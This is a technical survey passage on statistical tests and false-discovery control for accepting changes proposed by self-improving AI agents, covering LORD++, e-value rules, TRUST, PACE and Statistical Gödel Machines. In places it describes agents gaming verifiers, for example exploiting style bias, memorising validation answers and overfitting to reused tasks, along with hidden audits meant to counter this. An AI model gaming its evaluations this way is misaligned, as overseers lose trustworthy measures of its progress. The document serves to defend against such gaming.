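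- The sample is large enough to reveal the errors. If a verifier makes a serious error on 1% of tasks, 30 random labels will miss it about 74% of the time.

Each candidate needs new labels, because a different candidate can produce different errors. Arawjo checked the corrected tests at the 5% level, which is weak evidence of their accuracy at a ledger threshold such as 0.0002.

### Modelling the judge's error rates

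Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels in another way. They test whether a model's true failure rate is below a limit α. From a small labelled set, they estimate the judge's true positive rate, TPR (the share of bad answers it flags), and false positive rate, FPR (the share of good answers it wrongly flags). A model exactly at the limit should have a judged failure rate of

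α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The model passes if its judged failure rate is far enough below α′ to allow for chance and for the uncertainty in both estimates.

For example, let α be 25%, TPR 90% and FPR 10%, so that α′ is 30%. With 100 human labels, 25 of them for bad answers, and 10,000 judged answers, the judged failure rate has to be below about 25% to pass at the 5% level. A model needs a true failure rate of about 19% to have an even chance of passing. Almost all of the gap between 30% and 25% comes from uncertainty in the 100 human labels, so collecting more judged answers would hardly help.

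In the experiments, this test detected fewer good models than prediction-powered inference did. Its advantage is that the operator can see from the estimated error rates what is wrong with the judge.

To compare two versions, the operator has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. Using the same rates for both would make the style bias worse. With the first judge described above, the correction would divide the false 2-point gain by 0.6, raising it to 3.3 points.

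### Allowing for a fixed amount of bias

If the operator can be sure that B never exceeds b, testing Δ_V ≤ b is a valid test of Δ ≤ 0. In the style example, b is 2 points, and the worthless candidate now passes no more often than the threshold allows. More data helps again. A candidate with a real gain of 3 points and no style bonus passes the 0.0152 threshold about 12% of the time with 2,500 tasks and 43% with 10,000. But a candidate with a real gain of less than 2 points and no style bonus is very unlikely to pass, no matter how many tasks the operator uses.

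This method needs no new labels for each candidate, but the bound has to hold for candidates that don't exist yet. A bound based on last year's candidates may fail once the proposer finds a new way to get high scores from the verifier. Even a bound that the operator re-estimates with 99% confidence can add 0.01 to each test's chance of a false pass, and a fixed error of that size was already too large in the earlier example with 40 adoptions.

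### Candidates known to be no better

An operator can test the verifier on candidates designed to be no better than the incumbent, such as copies that give the same answers at greater length. If these copies gain 2 points, the operator has found the style bonus without any human scoring. In a simple check of this kind, Zhang and colleagues make the system rewrite any new verifier that accepts work known to be wrong, such as the task's untouched starting files. This catches a verifier that accepts almost anything, but not one that adds 2 points for style.

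The known-null candidates can also supply the p-value. If an operator tests k of them in the same way as the real candidate, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of known nulls that score at least as high) / (k + 1)

The operator can compute a p-value by ranking a candidate's verifier score among the scores of k candidates known to be worthless (known nulls). The p-value is valid if a worthless candidate from the proposer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), so the operator needs at least 65 known nulls to reach the ledger's first threshold and nearly 5,000 to reach the one at step 20. Reusing the same nulls for every candidate also makes the p-values dependent.

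The equal-ranking condition is the main weakness. If a proposer selects candidates by their verifier scores, its worthless candidates will have more bias than the operator's copies. The copies, which are known nulls, need to go through the same selection, and this is difficult if the proposer is also finding real improvements.

### A second verifier that the proposer can't see

Guo, Cao and colleagues added a hidden audit to their Atari experiment. Their method, SEAL, runs the candidate and the incumbent on secret game settings and rejects the candidate if it scores clearly worse. The model learns only whether the candidate passed. In the main Breakout experiment, all six models had higher final scores with SEAL than without protection. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, scored 30.0 instead of 7.9. When the models could also see the audit scores, five had lower final scores than when the audit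 scores were hidden and one had the same score, though each average came from only three runs.

In a smaller experiment, every method got the same number of candidates. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used only the model's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from keeping the old version when a new one failed, rather than from hiding the audit.

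SEAL's rule allows small losses, so it is not a test for improvement. To use a hidden verifier with LORD++, the operator could compute one p-value from each verifier and enter the larger one in the ledger. The larger p-value is valid if at least one of the two is valid for the hypothesis that the candidate is no better, even if the operator doesn't know which. This gives no protection if both verifiers have the same bias, as two judges from one model family might. Every decision also reveals a little about the hidden verifier to the proposer, so the limits on reusing a holdout apply to that verifier too.

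A hidden verifier can also be wrong by itself. In one run, SEAL accepted a Breakout program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates because they scored lower on the audit, so the worse program stayed in place. An operator would discover such a mistake only by rechecking past adoptions with a more reliable measure.

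## Online control with e-values instead of p-values

LORD++ controls the FDR only under strict conditions on how the p-values are related. Rules based on e-values need weaker conditions and let the operator stop a test at any time, but each candidate then needs stronger evidence to pass.

### Evidence as winnings

An e-value can be understood as the final wealth from betting against the null hypothesis. ZayxShawn's test starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on each disagreement, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, each bet has at most an even chance of winning, so the average multiplier is at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. The final wealth E therefore has an expected value of at most 1, which makes it an e-value.

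The operator fixes a threshold a before the test and adopts the candidate if E ≥ 1/a. In any single test, the pass indicator (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) is therefore at most a × E. Because E has an expected value of at most 1 for a worthless candidate, such a candidate passes with probability at most a, which is Markov's inequality.

The candidate with 15 wins in 20 disagreements ends with an e-value of 1.5^15 × 0.5^5, or about 13.7. The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, here 0.073, whereas the sign test gave 0.021 for the same results. The candidate would pass at step 5 of the worked ledger with the sign test but fail with the bet.

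In return, the operator can stop at any time. The running wealth is an e-process, so its value when the operator stops is an e-value, as long as the decision to stop uses only the results so far. The highest wealth reached along the way is not an e-value, because identifying it requires hindsight.

The size of the stake matters too. A candidate that wins 60% of disagreements is better, but betting half the wealth on it each time shrinks the wealth by about 3% per disagreement in the long run, while betting a quarter grows it by about 2%. The operator can average over several stakes instead of guessing the right one, because an average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they all use the same data. Guo averages eight bets with stakes from 3% to 82%, so the final wealth is always at least an eighth of the best bet's.

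### e-LOND and e-LORD

The simplest online rule for e-values is e-LOND. Its threshold is the same as LOND's:

α_t = α × γ_t × (R + 1)

where R is the number of adoptions so far and the γ values are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. The operator adopts candidate t if E_t ≥ 1/α_t.

As with LOND, a false adoption adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share. By Markov's inequality, a worthless candidate t therefore contributes at most α_t × E_t/(R + 1). The factor R + 1 cancels, which leaves α × γ_t × E_t, whose expected value is at most α × γ_t. Over all worthless candidates, these expected values add up to at most α.

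Because R has dropped out, e-LOND allows arbitrary dependence between the e-values. It only requires that each worthless candidate's e-value, taken on its own, has an expected value of at most 1. LOND with p-values has to divide its thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t to get the same protection. Xu and colleagues add that e-LOND controls the SupFDR, so its guarantee holds no matter when the operator stops the series.

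e-LORD, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, introduced, lets the spending respond to results. It starts with a budget B of α and sets

α_t = ω_t × B × (R + 1)

where ω_t is the fraction of the remaining budget to spend on this test. The budget then falls by α_t/(R + 1), whether or not the candidate passes. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the fraction rises after a failure and falls after an adoption.

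The proof is nearly the same, except that the charge α_t/(R + 1) now depends on earlier results. If a worthless candidate's e-value tended to be high when the charge was high, its expected contribution could exceed the expected charge. e-LORD therefore requires conditional validity, meaning that a worthless candidate's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. If the operator fixes every ω_t in advance, the charges are fixed as well, and e-LORD becomes e-LOND, which is valid under any dependence.

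The difference matters when an operator compares a planned list of candidates with the stored score of one fixed version. If an earlier candidate passed, the stored score is probably too low, so the next e-value is no longer valid given the past. e-LORD therefore loses its guarantee, but e-LOND keeps it if each e-value allows for the error in the stored score.

Neither rule protects against a candidate designed from its own test data. The combination of 50 lucky changes described earlier led by 5.6 standard errors despite having no real gain. A betting test tuned to leads of about three standard errors would give it an e-value of around 220,000. "Arbitrary dependence" allows any relation between different e-values, but each one still has to be valid. E-values don't correct verifier bias either, because the verifier's judgments determine the outcome of each bet.

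In an adoption loop, earlier decisions also determine which candidates exist, so Guo requires conditional validity even when using e-LOND. Testing each candidate on fresh tasks provides this validity and may make e-values unnecessary, because Zhang and colleagues prove that e-LORD's budget also controls the FDR with p-values that are valid given the past. An operator could then keep the more sensitive sign test and control the FDR itself, whereas LORD++ in such a loop supports only a claim about the mFDR. E-values are still useful if the operator wants to stop tests early or combine related results.

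### A budget that cannot grow

LORD++ adds α to the budget with each adoption after the first, whereas e-LORD never lets the total charge exceed the original α. In e-LORD, an adoption only raises the threshold that a given later charge allows. After R adoptions, that threshold is R + 1 times as high as it would be with none.

Suppose an operator plans 260 tests with α = 0.05 and gives each one an equal share of α, about 0.00019. With 40 evenly spaced adoptions, the thresholds add up to about 1.0, compared with a maximum of 2.0 under LORD++. The table shows how many disagreements a candidate would need if it won them all.

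| | Threshold | E-value needed | Wins needed, half-stake bet | Wins needed, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.00019 | 5,200 | 22 | 13 |
| Last candidate, after 40 adoptions | 0.0079 | 127 | 12 | 7 |

The last threshold is higher than the 0.004 that LORD++ gave in the earlier comparison, but LORD++ was using a schedule for an endless series. An equal split works only if the operator knows the number of tests.

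A long run of failures lowers later thresholds more lastingly under e-LORD than under LORD++. In the worked ledger, a first adoption at step 20 would have returned the LORD++ threshold to 0.0152, even though 97% of the starting wealth was gone. If e-LORD had used 97% of its budget before the first adoption, the next threshold could be at most 0.003, even if the operator used all the remaining budget on that test. Zhang and colleagues also give decaying-memory versions for long series, but these control the decaying-memory FDR, not the ordinary FDR.

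In a simulation of 500 correlated tests, SAFFRON's FDR rose far above the 5% target, while e-LORD stayed within it and detected many more real effects than e-LOND. On New York taxi data with a 10% target, e-LORD flagged 47 half-hour periods as unusual, four of them outside the five known events. e-LOND flagged 33, two of them outside those events.

### Making the budget go further

e-SAFFRON, from the same work, charges nothing for a test with an e-value of at least 1/λ and charges the others as e-LORD does. In exchange, it multiplies the opening budget by 1 − λ. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 0.1 instead of SAFFRON's usual 0.5, because this budget has no later income to make up for a small start. Like e-LORD, e-SAFFRON needs conditional validity.

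*SCORE* recovers budget from candidates that pass easily. The proof counts a pass as α_t × E_t, which is more than 1 whenever E_t exceeds the required 1/α_t, although a candidate can pass only once. SCORE returns the excess, α_t × E_t − 1, to the budget, up to the full amount the test used. With a threshold of 0.02, for example, a candidate needs an e-value of 50 to pass. An e-value of 51 gives an excess of 0.02, which is enough to restore the full amount. Since a single winning bet usually takes the e-value past the requirement by more than 1, most adoptions end up using no budget.

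Refunds have limited benefit if most candidates fail. In the plan with 260 tests and 40 adoptions, full refunds under SCORE's version of e-LOND would raise the last threshold by about 17% for the same adoptions. SCORE's version of e-SAFFRON also lowers the charge gradually as the e-value rises, so the charge is smaller for a near miss than for a clear failure. All these versions rely on conditional validity, so SCORE's version of e-LOND, unlike the original, does not tolerate arbitrary dependence.

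Online e-closure, the method of Xu and colleagues, improves on e-LOND and keeps that property. It considers every set S of candidates that might be the worthless ones. For each S, it combines the members' e-values into a single e-value E_S, giving the first member the weight γ_1, the second γ_2, and so on. It permits an adoption only if, for every S, the false share would be at most α × E_S if S were the worthless set. One of these sets is the true set of worthless candidates, and its E_S has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α.

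With α = 0.05 and the ledger's schedule, the first candidate needs an e-value of about 33 to pass. If it passes, e-LOND tests the second candidate at 0.0152, while the closed version tests it at 0.0608. The closed version's threshold is higher because the strong evidence for the first candidate allows the second to be treated as the first possibly worthless one, which gets the larger weight γ_1. The closed version also has a higher threshold when the first candidate falls short. If the first e-value is only 20, the second threshold is 0.0194, compared with 0.0076 under e-LOND.

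The number of calculations in the closed version grows with the square of the number of tests, and Xu and colleagues offer a faster variant for streams of thousands of tests. With a few hundred candidates, the computation is negligible compared with running the evaluations.

### Four controllers on the same evidence

Guo gave identical streams of e-values to four rules. Each stream had 500 tests, 5% of them with real improvements.

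| Rule | Share of real improvements detected | FDR observed |
|---|---|---|
| e-LOND | 0.619 | 0.00015 |
| e-LORD | 0.890 | 0.00055 |
| e-SAFFRON | 0.888 | 0.00055 |
| FWER control | 0.415 | 0.00020 |

With about 25 real improvements per stream, e-LORD found roughly seven more than e-LOND. Much of this gap may come from the schedule. Guo's e-LOND schedule gives about 64% of the budget to the first test and 92% to the first ten, which contain only 0.5 real improvements on average. An operator who knows that 500 tests are coming could probably recover much of the difference by using a flat schedule for e-LOND.

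The FWER rule uses α × γ_t without the factor R + 1, so the increase from 0.415 to 0.619 comes from giving credit for earlier adoptions. The comparison includes no p-value rules, so it doesn't measure what the operator loses by switching to e-values. Every observed FDR is below 0.1%, which suggests that even e-LORD was much stricter than it needed to be.

### TRUST

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) built TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing), an adoption rule for self-modifying agents based on e-LORD's budget. TRUST uses a non-inferiority test with a margin ε and limits the FDR for that test, called the "false evolution rate", to a chosen q. In the main experiments ε was 10 points and q was 30%, so the theorem guarantees that on average no more than 30% of adoptions lose 10 points or more.

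In a run with a fixed number of rounds, T, TRUST by default spends a fraction 1/(T − t + 1) of the remaining budget at round t, which is an equal share for each round left. A language model reads the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds, and rates the change on safety, preservation of the required output format, actionability, generality and limited scope. TRUST multiplies the default fraction by a factor based on this rating, within preset limits. A poor rating makes the test stricter. Bad ratings can't break the guarantee, because TRUST fixes the threshold before the new validation results arrive and the amounts spent still add up to at most q.

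To test a candidate, TRUST draws up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200 and runs both versions on each. It converts the score difference D, which lies between −1 and 1, to Y = (1 + D)/2. A candidate exactly ε worse has an average Y of (1 − ε)/2, or 0.45. For each task, TRUST multiplies its wealth by

1 + η × (Y − u)/u

where η is the stake and u is 0.45 plus a correction for reused tasks. It averages four stakes, from 10% to 75%, and adopts the candidate as soon as the average reaches 1/α_t.

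All 200 tasks go back into the pool after each round, and the proposer sees feedback on the ones used, which can bias scores when those tasks are reused. The correction for this bias adds ζ × β to u, where ζ is the chance that the next task has appeared before. With β = 0.01, u rises from 0.45 when every task is new to 0.46 when every task has appeared before. Because Y halves score differences, this allows for a bias of 2 points on reused tasks.

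In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a greedy rule, which adopts any candidate with a higher validation score, accepted a change to a coding agent that improved four of 40 validation problems, worsened two and left 34 the same. The validation score rose by 4 points, but the score on 300 test problems fell by 8. With all tasks reused, the same results would leave TRUST's wealth at about 4, short of the roughly 17 it requires after five adoptions with default spending. But the order of the tasks matters, because TRUST stops as soon as its wealth reaches the required level. If the two worsened problems had come last, the wealth would have reached about 30 before them, and TRUST would have adopted the change. Under the theorem, this would not be an error, because the loss is under 10 points.

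### What the TRUST experiments found

Gao and colleagues compared five rules on two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and a programming benchmark, APPS. They used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination of model and benchmark. PACE here is ZayxShawn's betting test at the 0.05 level, with no correction across rounds. The two SGM rules limit the chance of any false adoption over the whole run. The table gives averages over the six combinations. An update counts as inferior if it didn't raise the score on 300 test tasks.

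| Rule | Final gain, points | Inferior share of adoptions | Largest fall during a run, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 0.05 |

TRUST cut the inferior share from 45.59% to 2.78% and ended slightly ahead of the greedy rule. The theorem limits only losses of 10 points or more, but the 2.78% includes every update that failed to help. The standard errors imply that only two of TRUST's 30 runs contained an inferior adoption, compared with one of PACE's, which is too few to show which of the two makes fewer mistakes. TRUST did have the higher gain in all six combinations.

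The starting systems also contained deliberate faults. One was an instruction to answer every question with the first title the model saw. Repairing a fault like that produces a large gain, which a strict test can detect with 40 tasks. Small improvements in a mature system would be much harder to detect.

The margin had a large effect. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, TRUST adopted nothing when the margin was zero, but when it was 15 points, 58% of its adoptions were inferior and the largest fall averaged 5.3 points. The language model's contribution is less certain, because final scores on the same task averaged 44.91% with it and 43.78% without it, a difference smaller than either standard error.

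### Does β cover the bias from reuse?

The theorem assumes that β is large enough. This means that if a candidate is really at least 10 points worse, its expected result on reused tasks must be no more than 2 points better than a 10-point loss, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the right β from data. REUSE avoids this assumption by showing the proposer only the decisions, but its tests are much stricter.

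The experiments' design gives reason to doubt the assumption, at least in early rounds. The proposer drafts three changes, and the system screens them on 20 tasks from the previous round and submits the best. Those tasks stay in the pool, and the system reuses stored answers for identical inputs, so a lucky result repeats. Suppose the three drafts are equally good, with independent results, and each differs from the incumbent on 20% of tasks. On the 20 screening tasks, the winner then looks about 8.5 points better than it is. In round 2, only 40 tasks have been used, so the average bias on reused tasks is about 4.2 points, more than twice the allowance. Once all 200 have been used, the bias falls to about 0.85 points, which is within the allowance.

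If the allowance falls slightly short of the bias, it does little harm. Gao and colleagues' proof shows that if the expected wealth of a worthless candidate can reach c instead of 1, the limit on the false evolution rate rises from q to c × q. In round 2, only a fifth of the pool is old, so c is about 1.08 and the 30% limit rises to about 32%. If the bias exceeded the allowance by 5 points on every task, c could reach 2.7 and the limit would become 81%. With an excess of 10 points, the limit would be far above 100% and therefore meaningless.

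Biases that large are possible. In a separate stress test, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 tasks for both drafting and validation, with a greedy rule. The validation score rose by up to 24.44 points, but after ten rounds the test score was 2.15 points below its starting value. One update stored a validation question about Lady Gaga together with its answer. This raised the validation score, but the test score fell from 54.55% to 48.00%, with 13 answers scoring lower and none higher, so the bias of that single update was more than 6.5 points. A pool of 200 tasks dilutes this effect, but the proposer in the main experiments could also add past cases to memory.

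When Gao and colleagues varied β, the inferior share fell from 23% with no correction to 10% at β = 0.01 and zero at β = 0.03. The final gain was also smaller at 0.03. A larger β therefore makes the rule more cautious, but these results don't measure how large the bias was.

Anyone with the experiment's records could estimate the bias. Gao and colleagues scored every candidate, adopted or not, on the validation tasks and on 300 test tasks that the proposer never saw. An analyst could use half of the test tasks to identify candidates that lose at least 10 points and the other half to measure their true loss. Using the same half for both would exaggerate the losses and overstate the bias. For these candidates, the average result on the reused validation tasks minus the average result on the second half of the test tasks estimates the bias, which must be divided by two to compare it with β.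 With 60 such candidates, the standard error would be about 1 point if they were independent, barely enough to distinguish a bias of 2 points from one of 4.

The average bias can still be small when a few histories have a large bias, and the theorem requires the limit to hold in all of them. A tougher check is to plant a candidate that is known to lose more than 10 points but has the answers to used tasks in its memory, and measure its score on those tasks. An operator who can get fresh tasks for every round doesn't need β, but 30 rounds of 40 tasks would then require 1,200 tasks instead of 200.

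## Choosing which error to control, and what it costs in missed improvements

An adoption rule can reject improvements because its tests are weak or because it guarantees more. PACE limits the chance of a mistake on each candidate, LORD++ limits the share of adoptions that are mistakes, and Bonferroni limits the chance of any mistake in the whole series. An operator has to decide which guarantee is worth missing some improvements for.

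### Three error targets

Testing each candidate separately can let the expected number of false adoptions keep growing as long as testing continues, whereas familywise control limits the probability of making any false adoption, however long the series. FDR control is between the two because it permits more false adoptions only as total adoptions grow. The FDR can't exceed the FWER, since the share of adoptions that are false is zero in a run with no false adoptions and at most one in any other run.

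Stricter control makes real improvements harder to adopt. Suppose a candidate is 1.5 points better than the incumbent, the evaluation has 2,000 fresh tasks, and the two versions differ on 5% of them. The candidate passes at the 0.05 level about 91% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 260 candidates lowers the level to 0.00019, and the candidate then passes only 29% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, it would pass more than 99% of the time even at that level.

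For changes that are easy to undo, such as most prompt edits, familywise control is usually too strict because an occasional mistake is tolerable. If each false adoption takes about the same effort to find and reverse, the operator can simply limit their expected number. At 52 candidates a year, a level of 0.019 per candidate keeps the expected number of false adoptions to one a year. FDR control suits reversible changes better when good candidates may become rare, because LORD++ tightens its thresholds during a run of failures. FDR control also suits a team that needs to trust most of what it has adopted but can't recheck every change.

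Familywise control suits changes where one mistake is unacceptable, such as an update that could destroy customer records. A 5% chance of any mistake may still be too high for these changes, but a much lower limit is practical. Lowering it to 0.1% over 260 candidates raises the lead a candidate needs from about 3.55 standard errors to 4.47, which takes about 60% more tasks for the same chance of passing.

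### LORD++ and Bonferroni in a short series

In a short series, LORD++ is often no more lenient than Bonferroni, even though FDR control is the weaker guarantee. For 20 candidates and α = 0.05, Bonferroni tests each one at 0.0025. The table lists the LORD++ thresholds with the ledger's settings (W0 = 0.025 and γ_j = 6/(π²j²)).

| Step | No adoptions | Adoption at step 5 | Adoptions at steps 5 and 6 |
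|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0152 | 0.0152 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 7 | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.0345 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0019 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0027 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Until a candidate is adopted, LORD++ is more lenient than Bonferroni only for the first two candidates. By the fifth, its threshold is about a quarter of Bonferroni's. If the candidate with the 1.5-point gain arrives fifth, it passes 41% of the time under LORD++ and 58% under Bonferroni. If it arrives last, its chance of passing falls to 17% under LORD++ but stays at 58% under Bonferroni. With the flat default schedule, whose first threshold is about 0.0013, LORD++ is stricter than Bonferroni at every step until a candidate passes.

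One adoption raises the LORD++ threshold above Bonferroni's for two tests, and two adoptions in a row raise it for four. The advantage lasts only if adoptions continue. If every k-th candidate passes, the lowest LORD++ threshold under this schedule settles at α/k², while Bonferroni's threshold over n candidates stays at α/n. LORD++ therefore becomes more lenient at every step if at least one candidate in √n passes, at even intervals. That is about one in four for a series of 20 candidates and one in 16 for a series of 260.

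An operator who knows there will be exactly 20 candidates can avoid the problem by choosing different settings. With W0 = 0.05 and an equal share of 1/20 for each test, LORD++ starts with a threshold of 0.0025, the same as Bonferroni's. The threshold rises by 0.0025 with each adoption after the first, so it never falls below Bonferroni's. The remaining reason to prefer Bonferroni is its guarantee, which limits the probability of making even one false adoption and holds under any dependence between valid p-values.

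### PACE and the improvement an FDR rule missed

PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, is the betting test from the earlier discussion of peeking. It rejects a candidate if the problems run out before the wealth reaches 1/α. The wealth resets for each candidate, so earlier decisions don't make the test stricter or looser.

ZayxShawn tested whether PACE keeps real improvements by putting a harmful instruction into the prompts of Qwen2.5 models and having another model propose edits. Removing that instruction was the one large improvement available. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a greedy rule that kept every edit that raised the score made about three adoptions per run, and an audit judged 30% to 42% of them false. PACE adopted only the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model,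 PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much across the five runs that the difference in averages is unreliable. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE, so these results support testing each candidate more than they support betting.

When a milder instruction left only about 18 points to recover, PACE recovered 14 of them. The greedy rule recovered all 18, but 17% of its adoptions were false.

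ZayxShawn also tried an online FDR rule with a fixed schedule. At α = 0.01 it never adopted the real improvement, while PACE gained 58 points at the same level. When the evaluation set shrank from 40 problems to 20, the FDR rule gained 41 points and PACE gained 58. ZayxShawn includes these results among the evidence against correcting across rounds.

A betting test can miss a gain of 58 points on 40 problems because so few problems can't provide much evidence. That gain means about 23 more wins than losses. If there are no losses, the wealth ends at about 11,200, which is enough to pass any threshold above 0.00009. With the ledger's schedule at α = 0.01 and W0 = 0.005, the threshold falls below that at the sixth candidate. The exact sign test gives the same results a p-value of about 0.0000001, which would pass at any of the first 159 steps. If ZayxShawn's FDR rule used the betting test,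 much of its failure may have come from that test and the small evaluation set.

The experiment was also close to the worst case for an online FDR rule. It contained only one improvement, so the rule had no earlier successes to raise its thresholds and could only spend its starting wealth. In a long series with regular improvements, rewards from earlier adoptions would keep the thresholds higher.

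The experiments also provide little evidence about PACE's own errors over a long series, since each run contained few chances for a mistake. Based on the reported averages, PACE made two adoptions in the nine runs with no improvement to find, and both were false according to the audit. The FDR rule made none. These numbers are too small to rank the rules, but they show that PACE doesn't always reject noise.

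### Five hundred worthless candidates

At the opposite extreme, Guo tested a stream of worthless candidates one by one, with no correction across candidates. By the 500th candidate, the chance of at least one false adoption was 0.999.

If the tests were independent and equally risky, this result implies that each worthless candidate had about a 1.4% chance of passing, well within the 5% that PACE allows. Guo's result is therefore consistent with PACE's guarantee. Testing one such candidate a week would still give about an even chance of a false adoption within the first year and a 97% chance within five years.

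At that rate, 500 worthless candidates produce about seven false adoptions on average. Seven prompt edits that do nothing may be a minor nuisance, whereas seven replacements of the underlying model would be expensive. Because 0.999 is the same in both cases, an operator can't use it to judge whether per-candidate testing is good enough.

Most real series lie between one planted improvement and none at all. In Guo's comparison of four rules, about 25 of the 500 candidates were real improvements. The familywise rule missed about 15 of them and e-LORD missed about three, though part of that gap came from the familywise rule's schedule. An uncorrected test that passed 1.4% of the worthless candidates in those streams would have been expected to produce six or seven false adoptions and at most 25 true ones, so at least a fifth of expected adoptions would have been false. An operator might accept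 that for cheap, reversible changes to find the last few improvements.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of ever adopting a candidate that is no better than the current system.

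SGM freezes the candidate and reserves an error level for its test before anyone sees the results. One schedule is ordinary alpha-spending, which gives the k-th test a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). Failed tests use up their levels too. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of any false adoption is at most 5%. So with at least 95% probability, every adoption raises the average score, provided that the score keeps the same meaning and no candidate can alter the evaluator.

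#### What familywise control bought

Wu and colleagues compared SGM with testing every candidate at 0.05, using simulated runs of 40 proposals. The proposals were usually 25% strong improvements, 20% weak improvements, 30% changes with no effect and 25% harmful changes. Each observation was a win (+1) or a loss (−1), and the gain was the average score. The table shows results from the setting where this mix stayed constant, with 2,000 runs for each size of strong improvement.

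| Strong gain | Rule | Runs with a false adoption | Improvements adopted per run | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Each at 0.05 | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | SGM | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | Each at 0.05 | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | SGM | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

SGM gave up about 6% of the improvements that the per-candidate test adopted when strong improvements were large, and about three quarters when they were small. The mistakes it prevented were mostly harmless. At least 98.7% of the reduction in runs with a false adoption came from runs whose only mistakes were changes with no effect, and even the per-candidate test adopted a harmful change in at most one of 2,000 runs.

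The low error rate of the per-candidate test is consistent with Guo's result. Before each full test, a screen of four observations removed most proposals with no effect, so on average fewer than four of them per run reached the full test. At the same error rate per test, 500 full tests of proposals with no effect would produce at least one false adoption more than 99% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how the chance of adopting an improvement of 0.10 falls as tests accumulate. With at most 512 observations, their test detects it 28.7% of the time at the 0.05 level and 4.6% of the time at the tenth SGM level. A better test with the same limit on observations could raise the 4.6% to at most 14.6%, which would not restore the lost power. If the operator knew there would be 40 tests and divided the 0.05 equally among them, the best possible test would detect the improvement about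 22% of the time at every step.

In a second experiment, the candidates were settings for a program that computes integrals, and the score was the share of 36 problems solved accurately. A rule that used only an eight-observation screen made a false adoption in 76.5% of runs at the looser accuracy requirement. SGM and the per-candidate test made none, and both finished about two points higher than the screen alone, but they used more than eight times as many evaluations. Proper testing therefore improved on the screen in this experiment, but familywise control showed no benefit over testing each candidate separately.

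#### SGM in practice

There is much less evidence from real training. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100 and tested two updates on 25,000 random draws each. The first update was correct on 3,941 draws where the incumbent was wrong and wrong on 954 where the incumbent was right, so SGM adopted it. For the second, these counts were 401 and 405, so SGM rejected it. A test at 0.05 would have led to the same two decisions. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues don't count some earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the published confidence bounds don't support the adoptions shown in the graphs.

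Gao and colleagues compared SGM with TRUST and found SGM very restrictive, with its two versions together adopting three changes in 60 runs. This may be due more to the choice of statistical test than to the error target. With 40 tasks, the simple Hoeffding bound that Wu and colleagues describe requires a measured gain of about 39 points at the 0.05 level, before any correction for repeated tests. If the tasks have pass or fail results, a change can pass the sign test at SGM's first level of 0.025 with six wins and no losses, a gain of 15 points.

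Familywise control can also stop improvement permanently. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected total number of adoptions is finite if the error levels have a finite sum and the evidence one test can give for a candidate has a fixed limit. This holds even if real but modest improvements never run out, because the operator eventually needs more evidence than one test can give. The theorem gives no time by which adoptions will stop, and it no longer applies if the evaluation keeps growing. It also doesn't apply to LORD++ while adoptions continue, because each adoption adds to the total error level the rule can allocate.

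### Sengupta's certificate-gated agents

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds SGM's approach into a software agent called SEA. SEA can change its instructions, its tools and its limits on how long it searches, but not its underlying language model. Each decision produces a "certificate" that records the outcome and the error budget used.

Sengupta chose familywise control because he regards an adopted edit as irreversible. Wu and colleagues now take the more moderate view that an operator can often restore an old version but may not recover the resources spent or the opportunities missed in the meantime.

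The gate for harness changes runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain. The level for the k-th test is

δ_k = δ_0 / (3.39 × k × log²(k + 1))

where δ_0 is the total budget. The constant matters, because with a 2 in place of 3.39 the levels would add up to 1.69 times the budget. Sengupta found this error in what he calls the obvious schedule.

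The gate then subtracts ε times the distance between the two versions' score distributions, because deploying a change alters the tasks and data the agent encounters. The operator must know a safe value of ε. This distance is never smaller than the difference in average scores, so the correction removes at least a fraction ε of any measured gain. If ε is 1 or more, no improvement can pass unless the gate is set to allow small losses. Sengupta states that familywise control of the whole system has not been proven when the agent generates its own candidates and its changes affect later data.

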